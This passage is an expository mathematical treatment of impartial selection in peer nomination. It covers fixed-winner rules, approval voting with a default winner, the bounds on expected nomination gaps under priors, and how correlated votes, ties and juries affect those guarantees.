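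The a priori popularity model needs only one number for each candidate. Every voter nominates candidate j with probability pⱼ, independently of all other nominations. An organiser may have only each candidate's poll total because the pollster removed the details to protect respondents' anonymity. The model treats all voters alike, so it can't describe mathematicians who prefer to nominate mathematicians. In the simpler uniform model, every candidate has the same popularity p.

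Each model is a special case of the one before:

| Model | What the organiser knows | Numbers needed for ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Each voter's probability of nominating each set of candidates | 5,110 |
| A priori popularity | Each candidate's probability of a nomination from any voter | 10 |
| Uniform | One probability for all candidates | 1 |

Independence between voters makes the prior useful for predicting the result. A candidate's in-degree is then a sum of n independent yes-or-no votes, even in the opinion poll model, and the chance deviations of the individual votes largely cancel out. In the popularity model, the in-degree of candidate j has a binomial distribution with parameters n and pⱼ:

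Pr[dⱼ = k] = C(n, k) · pⱼᵏ · (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The mean is npⱼ and the standard deviation is √(npⱼ(1 − pⱼ)), which is never more than √n/2. These formulas fail when voters move together, as in the earlier example of a bloc of 400.

### Ignoring the votes

The simplest way to use such a prior is to award the prize to the candidate with the highest expected in-degree and ignore the votes. Caragiannis and colleagues call this the constant mechanism, and it is impartial because no vote affects the outcome. Without a prior, it has the worst possible guarantee, since the fixed winner may have no nominations while someone else has n. With a prior, its expected gap is at most 3 + √(n ln n) in all three models.

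The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which also appeared in the analysis of the random jury. For a sum d of n independent terms, each between 0 and 1, it states that

Pr[|d − E[d]| ≥ ν] ≤ 2e^(−2ν²/n).

If ν = √(n ln n), the right side is 2/n², so a given candidate's in-degree differs from its average by √(n ln n) or more with probability at most 2/n². We add up this bound over the n + 1 candidates to find that the probability of this happening to at least one of them is at most 2(n + 1)/n², which is at most 3/n when n is at least 2. This step, known as a union bound, doesn't require the candidates' in-degrees to be independent, so the proof covers the opinion poll model.

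Let t be the fixed winner and μₜ its expected in-degree, which is the highest in the group. If no candidate strays that far from their average, the highest in-degree Δ is below μₜ + √(n ln n). Otherwise Δ is at most n, and this happens with probability at most 3/n. Hence

E[Δ] ≤ μₜ + √(n ln n) + n · 3/n = μₜ + √(n ln n) + 3.

The winner has μₜ nominations on average, so the expected gap is at most 3 + √(n ln n).

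The organiser needs to know only the candidates' expected in-degrees, and only approximately. If the chosen candidate's expected in-degree is e below the highest, the same proof gives a bound that is larger by e. Caragiannis (2021) notes in *Impartial Selection, Additive Approximation Guarantees, and Priors* that rough estimates are enough to keep the bound at order √(n ln n).

### A matching lower bound

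Choosing the fixed winner differently would not improve the order of this bound. If every popularity is 1/2, all the candidates are equally good choices in advance, and whoever the organiser picks receives n/2 nominations on average. But one of the other n candidates will probably receive more by chance, with a lead of the same order as the bound.

To measure this luck, Caragiannis and colleagues use an inverse Chernoff bound, which gives a minimum probability for a large deviation where Hoeffding's inequality gives a maximum. If B is binomial with parameters n and 1/2, and δ is between 0 and 1/10, then

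Pr[B ≥ n/2 + δn] ≥ e^(−3δ²n)/√(2n).

Take δ = √(ln n/(6n)), which is small enough once n is at least 80. The exponential is then 1/√n, so each of the other candidates has at least n/2 + √(n ln n/6) nominations with probability at least 1/(n√2). Their in-degrees are independent, so the probability that at least one of them reaches this level is at least

1 − (1 − 1/(n√2))ⁿ ≥ 1 − e^(−1/√2) ≥ √2 − 1,

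or about 0.41. When this happens, the highest in-degree exceeds n/2 by at least √(n ln n/6). When it does not, the highest in-degree is at least the fixed winner's, which still averages n/2 because it is independent of the others. The expected gap is therefore at least

(√2 − 1) · √(n ln n/6) ≥ (1/6)√(n ln n).

### What this means for 10,000 votes

With n = 10,000 and every popularity equal to 1/2, the two proofs place the expected gap between about 51 and 307 nominations. A normal approximation gives a more precise figure. Each in-degree has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50, so its distribution is close to a bell curve. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average of the largest of m independent draws from a standard bell curve:

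(0.2069 · ln(ln m) + 0.942)⁴.

For m = 10,001 this is about 3.86 standard deviations, or 193 nominations, so the most popular candidate has about 5,193 nominations on average and the fixed winner has 5,000. Most of the gap between 193 and the upper bound of 307 comes from the union bound, which is loose here. A standard argument using the moment generating functions of the in-degrees lowers the upper bound to √(n ln(n + 1)/2), or about 215.

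Without a prior, the gap could be 10,000, and no deterministic impartial rule can guarantee a smaller one. For a million voters, ignoring the votes and choosing a fixed winner gives a bound of about 3,720 nominations, compared with about 76,000 for the random jury from the previous section, although the jury's bound does not depend on a prior.

The loss is largest when the candidates are equally popular, and it shrinks quickly once there is a favourite. If one candidate has popularity 0.52 and the other 10,000 have 0.50, the favourite receives 5,200 nominations on average, slightly more than the expected highest count among the others. Choosing the favourite then loses fewer than 20 nominations on average. With a popularity of 0.60, the favourite's expected count is 20 standard deviations above that of any other candidate, so the favourite practically always comes first.

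A small gap can still be large relative to the top count. If all popularities are 0.01, the fixed winner receives 100 nominations on average and the candidate with the most nominations receives about 140. The gap of 40 is much smaller than 193, but the fixed winner has only about 70 per cent of the top count.

### Does the rule only reward reputation?

Caragiannis and colleagues give the example of a best-paper award at a conference, where a paper's a priori popularity could depend on its authors' esteem or affiliation. The constant mechanism would then give the prize to the paper with the most esteemed authors, regardless of what anyone thought after reading it. Few conferences would accept this, even with a proof that the winner's vote count is close to the highest.

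The guarantee concerns nominations, which measure merit well only if the voters judge well. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment in which reviewers assessed the same paper with different author names or none. Rejection was recommended by 23 per cent of reviewers who saw only the name of a Nobel laureate, 48 per cent of those who saw no name, and 65 per cent of those who saw only the name of a little-known author. If voters behave like this, a famous name attracts nominations, and a prior based on fame predicts them well. The fixed winner's gap would be small, but that would not be evidence that the paper was good. An ordinary vote count would have the same bias.

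Other signs of status may predict votes poorly. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes an experiment in which 4,147 scientists from six disciplines rated abstracts with varying author countries and institutions. These had little effect on the ratings. An organiser who used affiliation to estimate popularity might therefore pick the wrong favourite, in which case the bound would no longer apply. The experiment did not test the effect of a famous person's name, so it doesn't contradict the result of Huber and colleagues.

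A deeper problem is that the models do not allow a candidate to be better than expected. In the popularity model, a candidate who gets more nominations than expected has only been lucky, and a second vote by similar voters would probably favour someone else. Missing the 193 extra nominations in the example therefore loses no quality. But a best-paper award is meant to find papers that are better than their authors' reputations suggested, and such a paper impresses many readers at once.

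Suppose 100 voters each nominate a famous author's paper with probability 0.4. Twenty papers by unknown authors each have a 1 in 10 chance of being outstanding. Voters nominate an outstanding paper with probability 0.9 and any other with probability 0.2, so an unknown author's paper gets 27 nominations on average. The constant mechanism always chooses the famous author's paper. In 88 per cent of years at least one of the others is outstanding, and the most nominated paper gets about 45 more nominations on average than the chosen one. For 100 independent voters, the bound on this gap is 24.5. It fails here because the voters' opinions all depend on the quality of the paper, which the organiser doesn't know, and so are correlated.

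### What the voters lose

The constant mechanism also gives voters no say in the result, so they have no reason to lie or even to vote. Besides the two conditions on unanimous votes that no impartial rule can meet together, Holzman and Moulin propose that every voter should be able to change the outcome in some situation and that everyone should be able to win. A fixed winner fails all four conditions, while the district rules described earlier fail only one, because their default winner can win without any votes.

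The advantage of a fixed winner is that the organiser never needs to know who voted for whom. Holzman and Moulin proved that, when everyone nominates exactly one other person, fixed winners are the only impartial rules whose result depends only on the vote totals. Under such a rule, Clara cannot affect whether she wins by moving her vote from David to Emma. Since only the totals matter, the same move by anyone else cannot affect it either, so whether Clara wins depends only on her own total. Suppose Clara wins when everyone has one vote. She must then win whenever she has one vote. If David could ever win with some total, both he and Clara would have to win when he has that total and she has one vote, which is impossible, so only Clara can ever win.

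The rule is impartial only if the organiser's prior comes from something that members cannot influence in their own favour, such as the opinions of outsiders. If the organiser instead polls the members and gives the prize to the favourite, a member could improve their own chances by understating their support for a strong rival.

If the organiser accepts a lottery, reputation can also influence the result without deciding it. Cembrano and colleagues also apply their work on predictions to choosing a single winner. Always choosing the predicted favourite achieves the highest count if the prediction is right but may achieve nothing if it is wrong. Flipping a coin to choose between the predicted favourite and the permutation rule, which calls people in random order, guarantees 3/4 of the highest count if the prediction is right and 1/4 if it is wrong. But if everyone else nominates only David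 and he is not the predicted favourite, he can lose the prize half the time.

Their alternative runs the permutation rule every time but calls the favourite late. Everyone else gets a random number between 0 and 1, the favourite gets 3/4, and the organiser calls people in increasing order. On average, three quarters of the favourite's nominators come before the favourite, so their nominations count. The guarantees are again 3/4 for a correct guess and 1/4 for a wrong one, and no impartial rule with the first guarantee can improve on the second. David now wins unless he is one of the first two people called, which is unlikely in a large group.

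## Approval voting with a default winner

A fixed winner ignores the votes, and in the earlier example with 10,000 voters and equally popular candidates, it fell short of the most-nominated candidate by about 193 nominations on average. Approval voting with default (AVD), which Caragiannis and colleagues analyse in their paper on prior information, counts the votes and uses the fixed winner only when the result is close. Caragiannis informally describes it as choosing the candidate with the most nominations, or a default winner picked in advance if there is a tie. In the a priori popularity model, AVD's expected gap is at most of order ln² n, while a fixed winner's can be of order √(n ln n).

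### Which nominations count

The organiser cannot look for ties in the plain totals, because candidates could then make or break a tie with their own nominations. The exact rule therefore leaves some nominations out of each comparison. The group again has n + 1 agents. The organiser names as the default, t, the agent with the highest expected number of nominations under the prior, and then compares every pair of agents:

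- To compare two agents other than t, the organiser ignores the nominations made by those two agents and by t.
- To compare an agent with t, the organiser ignores the nominations made by that agent and by t.

In each comparison, the agent with more remaining nominations beats the other. An agent who beats all the others wins the prize. If there is no such agent, t wins.

The rule is impartial because the organiser ignores an agent's nominations in every comparison that involves that agent. Agents therefore cannot affect which of the others they beat, and an agent other than the default, t, can win only by beating all the others. Agent t also wins when nobody beats everyone else. This depends on comparisons between other agents, but the organiser ignores t's nominations in those as well.

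Holzman and Moulin's plurality with default is the same rule for groups in which everyone must nominate exactly one person. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm extend the idea to impartial rules that sometimes select nobody. They delete a default agent's nominations, run the rule on the remaining ones, and give the default agent any leftover probability of winning. The result is still impartial because the default agent's nominations no longer affect the outcome.

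AVD never selects anyone with fewer nominations than the default, t. If another agent k wins, then k has beaten t, so k has at least one more nomination than t when the organiser ignores those made by k and t. Restoring the ignored nominations adds at most one to t's total, from k, and cannot lower k's total. So k has at least as many nominations as t.

This holds for every possible set of votes, whatever the prior. AVD is therefore never worse than always giving the prize to t, and the bound of 3 + √(n ln n) for a fixed winner applies to AVD in all three voter models.

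### An election with five agents

Suppose the agents are t, a, b, c and d. Agents b, c and t nominate a, while a and d nominate b. Thus a has three nominations, b has two and the others have none. The comparisons involving a are:

| Comparison | Nominations ignored | Remaining count |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | those made by a, b and t | 1–1 |
| a against c | those made by a, c and t | 1–0 |
| a against d | those made by a, d and t | 2–0 |
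| a against t | those made by a and t | 2–0 |

Since a and b tie and no other candidate beats everyone, the prize goes to t, who has no nominations, and the gap is three. If d nominates a instead of b, a beats b by 2–0 and wins with four nominations.

The original votes also show why the organiser has to ignore the nominations made by a, b and t when comparing a with b. If the organiser left out only t's nominations, the count would be 2–2, and a could win by withdrawing its nomination of b. If the organiser left out only the nominations made by a and b, a would win 2–1, and t could win instead by withdrawing its nomination of a. Under the actual rule, neither withdrawal affects the result.

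The loss can be much greater in a larger group. If everybody nominates a and b, and nobody nominates t, then a and b tie and t wins with a gap of n, the largest possible. Cembrano and colleagues proved that every deterministic impartial rule fails this badly on some set of votes. AVD's guarantee can therefore hold only on average, and only if ties for first place are rare.

### Only a near tie can cost much

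Let h be the highest number of nominations that anyone receives. If some agent w beats everyone, w has at least h − 1 nominations. When the organiser compares w with an agent who has h nominations, the organiser ignores at most two of that agent's nominations, those from w and t. This leaves at least h − 2, and w must have more than that.

If nobody beats everyone, t wins. Suppose t wins and no agent with h nominations beats t. When the organiser compares t with a top agent, the top agent loses at most the nomination from t, so it keeps at least h − 1. Since the top agent does not beat t, t also has at least h − 1 nominations.

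A loss of two or more therefore requires that the default t wins even though some agent i with h nominations beats t. Since i does not beat everyone, there is another agent j whom i does not beat. The organiser ignores at most two of i's nominations when comparing i with j, so j has at least h − 2. So AVD loses more than one nomination only if two agents other than the default finish within two nominations of each other at the top. The loss is then h minus the default's total.

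### How large the loss can be

The proof must now bound this loss and the probability of a near tie, both of which depend on how widely the totals spread around their averages. Suppose μ of the n voters are expected to nominate the default, and let ξ be the smaller of μ and n − μ. The default's total has a standard deviation of at most √ξ.

Chernoff bounds, which are sharper than Hoeffding's inequality when ξ is small compared with n, show that the default's total differs from μ by more than 4√(ξ ln n) with probability at most about n^(−5.33) on each side. No other agent has a higher expected total, so the bound on exceeding μ + 4√(ξ ln n) also holds for each of them. The loss in a near tie is thus at most 8√(ξ ln n), except in events so rare that they add less than one nomination to the average loss.

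This step assumes that ξ is at least 8,200 ln n. Suppose it is smaller. If the default agent's expected total includes almost everybody's nomination, then so does the winner's, and the gap is below 8,200 ln n. Otherwise, every agent's expected total is below 8,200 ln n. It is then extremely unlikely that anyone receives more than 9,000 ln n nominations, so the expected gap is at most about 9,000 ln n.

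### How likely a near tie is

According to Caragiannis, the analysis depends on the hazard rate of the binomial distribution. For a random count X, the hazard rate at y is Pr[X = y]/Pr[X > y]. It is small if an agent who receives at least y nominations will probably receive more than y, and in that case two agents are unlikely to end up with the same number.

To bound the hazard rate, compare the probabilities of neighbouring counts. If X is binomial with parameters n and p, then

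Pr[X = y + 1]/Pr[X = y] = (n − y)/(y + 1) · p/(1 − p).

With n = 10,000, p = 1/2 and y = 5,180, roughly where the leading agents finish, the ratio is 0.93. Each successive count is about 7 per cent less likely than the one before, so the probability falls by a factor of e in about 13 steps. The 13 counts just above 5,180 are each at least 1/e times as likely as 5,180, and together at least 13/e, or 4.8, times as likely. The hazard rate at 5,180 is therefore at most 1/4.8, or about 0.21. Its actual value is about 0.08.

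The same argument works for any popularity. Within the plausible range, the probability of a count takes a number of steps of order √(ξ/ln n) to fall by a factor of e, so the hazard rate is at most of order √(ln n/ξ). The exact statement that Caragiannis and colleagues prove is

Pr[X = h − ℓ] ≤ 264e · √(ln n/ξ) · Pr[X > h] for ℓ = 0, 1 or 2,

where 264e is about 718. Although ξ describes only the default, the inequality holds for every agent who might plausibly tie at the top. Such an agent must have an expected total close to the default's, and therefore a similar spread.

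### Why ξ cancels

In the a priori popularity model, the agents' totals are independent, so we can multiply the probabilities for a top agent i with h nominations and an agent j close behind. Writing dₖ for agent k's total, the expected loss from near ties is at most the sum, over all h and all pairs i and j other than t, of

E[(h − dₜ)⁺] · Pr[dᵢ = h] · Pr[h − 2 ≤ dⱼ ≤ h] · Pr[the remaining agents have at most h].

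The proof applies the hazard bound to both i and j. The sum over pairs for a given h is then at most

3 · 718² · (ln n/ξ) · Σ Pr[dᵢ > h] · Pr[dⱼ > h] · Pr[the remaining agents have at most h].

The factor of 3 comes from the three possible values of dⱼ. The last sum counts each pair in both orders, so it equals twice the probability that exactly two agents other than the default have more than h nominations. It is therefore at most 2. (The published proof leaves out this factor of 2, which changes only the constant.)

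It remains to add up over h. There are at most 8√(ξ ln n) plausible values, and for each of them the default is at most 8√(ξ ln n) behind. The total is thus at most a constant times

64 · ξ ln n · (ln n/ξ) = 64 ln² n.

When ξ is large, the organiser loses more nominations in a tie, but ties happen less often, so the spread of the totals cancels out. The theorem therefore covers elections in which candidates expect half of all possible nominations as well as those in which they expect 1 per cent.

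### A lower bound of order ln n

Caragiannis and colleagues also proved that AVD's expected gap is at least of order ln n when every agent has popularity 1/2. There are at least √(n/ln n)/6 counts d that any given agent exceeds with probability of order 1/n, so about one agent exceeds each of them. All of these counts lie at least √(n ln n/6) above the average of n/2.

The default wins, and AVD loses at least √(n ln n/6) nominations, if the following things happen together:

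- The default has at most n/2 nominations, which has a probability of at least 1/2.
- Two other agents each have exactly d nominations when the organiser ignores those made by t and by the pair themselves.
- Everyone else has at most d − 1.

At these counts, the hazard rate is also at least of order √(ln n/n), so a given agent has exactly d nominations with probability of order (1/n) · √(ln n/n). There are about n²/2 pairs of agents, so the probability that some pair ties at d is of order ln n/n. The probability that no other agent reaches d nominations does not shrink as n grows. Summing over about √(n/ln n) values of d gives a probability of order √(ln n/n) that such a tie occurs. The loss from a tie is of order √(n ln n), so these ties contribute an expected loss of order ln n.

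### The extra factor of ln n

The upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of ln n, which enters when the proof sums over h. For each h, the proof replaces the probability that exactly two agents have more than h nominations with a constant. But summed over all h, these probabilities equal the average gap in nominations between second and third place. For example, if second place has 5,180 nominations and third place has 5,170, exactly two agents have more than h nominations for the ten values of h from 5,170 to 5,179.

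With 10,000 equally popular agents and p = 1/2, that distance is about 6 nominations, while the proof allows for 8√(ξ ln n), which is more than 1,700. In general, when all agents are equally popular, the distance is of order √(ξ/ln n), and the proof allows for order √(ξ ln n), which is larger by a factor of ln n. Using the true distance instead gives an upper bound of order ln n for these elections.

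We cannot simply do the same when popularities differ, because two stars may finish far ahead of everyone else, which makes the distance between second and third place large. Another way of organising the sum avoids the difficulty by using the hazard bound only once. Fix an agent j other than t, and let h now be the highest total among the other agents, again leaving out t. The probability that j finishes at most two nominations below h, or level with it, is

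Σₕ Pr[the best of the others has h] · Pr[h − 2 ≤ dⱼ ≤ h].

By the hazard bound, this is at most

3 · 718 · √(ln n/ξ) · Σₕ Pr[the best of the others has h] · Pr[dⱼ > h].

The sum on the right is the probability that j finishes strictly ahead of all the others. Only one agent can do that, so these probabilities sum to at most 1 over all j. A near tie for first place therefore has probability at most about 2,150 · √(ln n/ξ), again apart from very rare events. The loss in such a tie is at most 8√(ξ ln n), so the expected loss is at most about 17,200 ln n.

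AVD's expected gap is thus at most of order ln n for every prior in the a priori popularity model. The lower bound shows that this bound is tight for AVD up to a constant factor.

### The size of the constants

The constants in the published theorems are so extreme that the bounds give little information about any election that could take place. The upper bound multiplies ln² n by 10⁸, which is roughly 3 · 64 · 718², where 718 is squared because the proof uses the hazard bound twice. For a million agents, the smallest group the proof considers, this gives 19 billion nominations, although nobody can receive more than a million. The lower bound has a constant of about 1 in 2.4 million, which gives 0.000006 nominations for the same group.

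The bound of 10⁸ ln² n is below n, the largest gap any rule can have, only with more than about 6 × 10¹⁰ agents, several times the world's population. It is below the fixed winner's bound of √(n ln n) only with more than about 10²¹ agents. Using the hazard bound once lowers these thresholds to a few hundred thousand and about seven billion, which are still too large for a learned society.

Most of the excess comes from the hazard bound. For a million agents with popularity 1/2, the bound is 3.8, while the true hazard rate near the top is about 0.01. Caragiannis and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, and a proof for realistic group sizes would need a more careful version of this step.

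An organiser with 10,000 voters still has a better bound. AVD always does at least as well as its default, so its expected gap is no larger than the fixed winner's, which is at most about 193 in the example.

### An estimate for realistic groups

We can estimate what AVD achieves by multiplying the chance of a tie by the loss in a tie. The following heuristic estimate assumes that every popularity is 1/2 and approximates the totals with a bell curve.

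The leading agents finish about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. One standard deviation is √n/2, so they have about √(n ln n/2) more nominations than the default has on average, which is the loss in a tie. Near the leaders' count, the probability of each successive total is lower than that of the previous one by a fraction λ of about √(8 ln n/n), which is also roughly the hazard rate.

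The chance of a tie is about λ/2. A lead of exactly one nomination has a probability of about λ, and a tie is about half as likely because a lead of one can occur with either agent ahead. Daly (2025), in *Approximations for the number of maxima and near-maxima in independent data*, gives a more precise version for counts whose probabilities fall by the same fraction λ at every step. The number of observations that share the highest value then closely follows a logarithmic distribution, under which the chance of a tie is 1 + λ/ln(1 − λ), or about λ/2 when λ is small. In Daly's simulations with only 20 observations and λ between 0.1 and 0.2, this approximation was wrong by about one part in 100,000.

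AVD looks for ties after leaving out up to three agents' nominations, but the adjusted counts have almost the same distribution as the totals, so the chance is nearly the same. The estimated gap is therefore

√(2 ln n/n) · √(n ln n/2) = ln n,

or about 9 nominations for n = 10,000. The figure of √(2 ln n) standard deviations is accurate only for enormous groups, however. The bell curve itself gives somewhat lower estimates:

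| Number of voters, n | Chance of a tie | Loss in a tie | Estimated gap of AVD | Gap of a fixed winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 47 | 5 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 4% | 180 | 7 | 193 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 2,330 | 11 | 2,430 |

The average gap only about doubles when the group becomes a thousand times as large, but the gap varies widely between elections. With 10,000 voters, AVD usually picks someone with the most nominations or one fewer, but in about one election in 26 it picks a default who is about 180 nominations behind the leader.

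The same estimate for a popularity of 0.01 shows how the spread of the totals cancels out. With 10,000 voters, the leading agents have about 138 nominations and the default has about 100. The totals are so close that about one election in six ends in a tie, but each tie loses fewer than 40 nominations, so the estimated gap is about 6.

Results on ties for first place in round-robin tournaments, where everyone plays everyone else once, support the rate in the heuristic. Richard Epstein stated in 1967 that if all players are equally strong, the probability of a single top scorer approaches 1 as the number of players grows, but a proof appeared only in 2024. *Distinct Extreme Scores in Random Round-Robin Tournaments* (Malinovsky, 2026) extends this result, showing that a slowly growing number of top places are also free of ties. The expected number of tied pairs among roughly the top k players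 is at most of order k²√(ln(n/k)/n), which for small k shrinks at nearly the same rate as the chance of a tie in the nomination model. The totals in a tournament are not independent, since one player's win is another's loss, so the rate does not seem to require that the candidates' totals be exactly independent.

### What the prior contributes

AVD uses the prior only to choose the default, and a poor choice does less harm than it would with a fixed winner. Suppose the organiser of the election with 10,000 voters picks a default with popularity 0.49, while everyone else has 0.50. Using that candidate as a fixed winner would add 100 nominations to the gap on average. Under AVD, the mistake matters only in the 4 per cent of elections that end in a tie, so it adds about 4 nominations to the estimated gap.

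A very poor default undoes most of the benefit. If the organiser picks someone whom nobody will nominate, each tie loses about 5,180 nominations, and the estimated gap rises from 7 to about 200. The gap would be about as large if the organiser gave the prize to one of the popular agents without counting any votes.

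## Where the gain stops in impartial selection

The estimate that AVD loses about 7 nominations among 10,000 voters assumes that voters act independently, that each voter's nominations of different candidates are independent, that the organiser knows the popularities, and that success is measured by the gap in nominations. Dropping any one of these assumptions can remove much of the gain, although a different rule sometimes restores it.

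### Two people and a ratio guarantee

Suppose a group has only two members, Clara and David, and each independently nominates the other with a known probability p. The highest number of nominations is 1 if either is nominated and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

Under any impartial rule, let c and d be the probabilities that Clara and David win when both have a nomination. These add up to at most 1. If David nominates Clara but she does not nominate him, only Clara's own vote has changed, so she still wins with probability c. In the opposite case, David wins with probability d. The winner's average number of nominations is therefore

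(c + d)p² + cp(1 − p) + dp(1 − p) = (c + d)p ≤ p.

The highest count averages 2 − p times the most that the winner's count can average. With p = 0.01, the highest count averages 0.0199 and the winner's count at most 0.01. Caragiannis and colleagues use this example to prove that no impartial rule, even a randomised one, has a ratio better than 2 for every prior. The permutation rule achieves 2 without a prior. Assuming independence often rules out the hardest priors in auctions, but it does not help here because the prior in this example belongs to the uniform model, the simplest of the three.

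The argument also works in larger groups if nominations are so rare that there is almost never more than one. A lone nomination is as likely to go from Clara to David as from David to Clara, and the nominee's chances of winning in these two cases add up to at most 1, so the nominee wins at most half the time.

If the organiser always gives the prize to Clara, the gap in the two-person example is no more than p − p², which is at most a quarter of a nomination. In the election with 10,000 voters and popularities of 1/2, a fixed winner gets 96 per cent of the highest count. The factor of 2 thus applies to elections with very few votes.

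### Candidates with identical support

The opinion poll model allows one voter's nominations of different candidates to be correlated, and AVD can do badly when they are. Caragiannis and colleagues start with n + 1 agents of popularity 1/2 and add a copy of each. The copies do not vote, and everyone who nominates an agent also nominates its copy. An agent and its copy always have the same count, so no agent beats all the others. AVD therefore always gives the prize to the default, and its expected gap is of order √(n ln n), like that of any fixed winner. With n = 10,000, the gap is about 193 nominations instead of 7.

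Other impartial rules do well on this construction. Since the copies do not vote, the organiser can give the prize to the most-nominated copy with no loss. Caragiannis and colleagues call the construction fragile because it exploits one detail of AVD.

A more general fix is to break ties by a fixed order of names whenever AVD compares two agents other than the default. The rule remains impartial because the order does not depend on the votes and the organiser still ignores both agents' nominations. If the copies come before the originals in this order, the estimated gap in the example falls from 193 to about 4.

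The repair also helps when candidates' totals are independent. The prize no longer goes to the default when two leaders tie. A loss of more than three nominations now requires three agents who finish within four nominations of the top and beat one another in a cycle. With 10,000 voters and popularities of 1/2, this happens in roughly one election in 500 by a rough estimate, which would reduce the gap from about 7 nominations to less than one. The lower bound of order ln n does not apply to this version, because the proof of that bound relies on ties between two agents. Caragiannis listed variations of AVD among the open problems in his 2021 talk.

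Breaking ties does not solve the problem for every opinion poll prior. Suppose the candidates come in trios, and each outside voter nominates either all three members of a trio or none. Within one trio, Clara nominates David, David nominates Emma and Emma nominates Clara, so their totals are equal. When the organiser compares Clara with David and ignores the votes those two cast, Emma's nomination of Clara counts but Clara's nomination of David does not. Clara therefore beats David by one, and in the same way David beats Emma and Emma beats Clara. If every trio votes like this, nobody outside the default's own trio can beat everyone, and the gap is again of order √(n ln n).

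The organiser can avoid the problem in this example by letting only one member of each trio stand, while still counting the votes of the other two. But fixing known examples one by one does not produce a rule that works for every prior. Caragiannis and colleagues left open whether some deterministic rule has a gap that grows no faster than a power of ln n throughout the opinion poll model. They suggest starting with groups in which everyone nominates exactly one person. Exact copies cannot arise there, because a vote for one candidate cannot also go to another.

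### Voters who move together

All three models assume that voters are independent. To show why, Caragiannis and colleagues describe two blocs, A and B, of 4k voters each. Either all voters in bloc A nominate candidate a or none do, each with probability 1/2, and bloc B independently does the same for candidate b.

In the 2021 version of the example, AVD is supposed to choose the default every time because of ties, but it does not. If only one bloc votes, its candidate beats everyone and wins. If both blocs vote, a and b tie for the highest count, and the default is one of them. AVD therefore loses nothing in either case.

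The example works if a and b each have a twin who receives the same nominations. Nobody then beats everyone else, so the default always wins, with 2k nominations on average. The highest count is 4k with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, or 3k on average, so AVD falls k short on average. With k = 100, that is a shortfall of 100 nominations in a group of 804.

In this example, a jury of two always gives the prize to a candidate with the highest count, although Caragiannis and colleagues conclude that "there is not much one can achieve" when votes are correlated. The organiser asks one member of each bloc. If the juror from A nominates a, the prize goes to a, and otherwise it goes to b. This works because each juror's vote reveals the votes of the whole bloc.

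A weaker guarantee holds for every correlated prior. The random jury described earlier has an average gap of at most order n^(2/3) ln^(1/3) n on every set of votes. Caragiannis and colleagues draw it without looking at the votes, so it is a lottery over fixed juries. By the averaging argument, under any known prior at least one of these fixed juries has an average gap no larger than the lottery's. Neither of their papers draws this conclusion, but it needs no further assumption.

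With the best fixed jury, the gap as a share of the group shrinks toward zero as the group grows, whereas AVD loses an eighth of the group in the example with twins. For a million voters, the best fixed jury loses at most about 76,000 nominations, and AVD loses 125,000 in that example. The jury's general bound is smaller than AVD's loss in the example only for groups of more than about 200,000, though the jury of two shows how loose that bound can be. Finding the best jury may also be hard, because the proof shows that one exists without identifying its members.

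Suppose votes can be correlated and the designer knows the prior. By the minimax theorem, the loss of the best deterministic impartial rule under the worst prior equals the smallest worst-case loss of any lottery over such rules, chosen without a prior. The theorem applies because there are finitely many possible votes and deterministic impartial rules. The case with a single nomination shows that this loss is at least half a nomination, and it is at most of order n^(2/3) ln^(1/3) n. Caragiannis's talk lists as open whether a constant loss is possible.

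### Lotteries that no fixed rule can replace

The averaging argument covers only lotteries over deterministic impartial rules, and some randomised impartial rules are not such lotteries. Niemeyer and Preusser (2023), in *Simple Allocation with Correlated Types*, study a planner who gives an object to one member of a group. Each member has private information about the merits of the others, and the planner knows the joint distribution of information and merit. They prove that with at most three agents, every impartial rule that always awards the object is a lottery over deterministic ones. This can fail with four or more agents if at least three of them have something to report and at least one can choose among three reports.

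Their example has four agents and seven possible awards. Each award gives the object to a particular agent in a particular situation, and impartiality extends it to all situations that differ only in that agent's own report. The awards form a ring in which each conflicts with its two neighbours, because neighbouring awards would give the object to different agents in the same situation. A deterministic rule can make at most three of the seven awards, but a rule that flips coins can make each with probability 1/2. For one choice of merits, the randomized rule achieves an average merit of 3.5, while no deterministic rule exceeds 3.25.

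If each member of a group of four may nominate any number of the others, each has eight possible ballots, so such rules exist for nominations too. It is unclear whether these rules ever reduce the expected gap, because the merits in the example are not vote counts.

### Juries that share information

Niemeyer and Preusser also give reasons to favour juries. With three agents, the best rule chooses at most one juror in advance, and that juror, if there is one, decides between the other two agents.

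In large groups, juries are nearly optimal if any two agents have equally good information about a third. Suppose each person's merit depends on a fact that everyone knows and another that only that person knows, and the private facts are independent. An impartial rule cannot use a candidate's private fact to decide whether that candidate wins, and the fact reveals nothing about anyone else. The planner therefore loses nothing by ignoring all the candidates' reports and asking one additional person who knows the common fact. More generally, Niemeyer and Preusser show that if n agents are added to a group of n, a jury rule with the added agents as jurors does at least as well as any impartial rule for the original group. If merits are bounded, the gap between the best jury rule and the best impartial rule shrinks to zero as the group grows.

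Their planner cares about merit, and votes are only evidence of it. This fits the earlier best-paper example, where the fixed winner did badly because the voters' opinions all depended on the papers' quality. That dependence also makes a jury effective. On average, 27 of 30 jurors nominate an outstanding paper and 12 nominate the famous author's, so the jury almost always recognises an outstanding one. When votes are independent, one juror's vote gives no information about the others' votes.

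A jury unavoidably gives some members more influence than others. Niemeyer and Preusser prove that an impartial rule must ignore the votes if it always awards the object and gives all voters the same influence on any given candidate's chances. Holzman and Moulin had found a similar result for deterministic rules with single votes.

If the candidates all know who deserves the prize, an impartial lottery can do better than any jury. Suppose Clara, David and Emma know which of them are deserving, but the organiser does not. Each person is eligible if both of the others vouch for them. An eligible person wins with probability 1/m, where m is the number of people who would be eligible if the organiser ignored that person's report. If they all report honestly, the prize goes to a random deserving person whenever there is one. The organiser may have to withhold the prize if the reports conflict.

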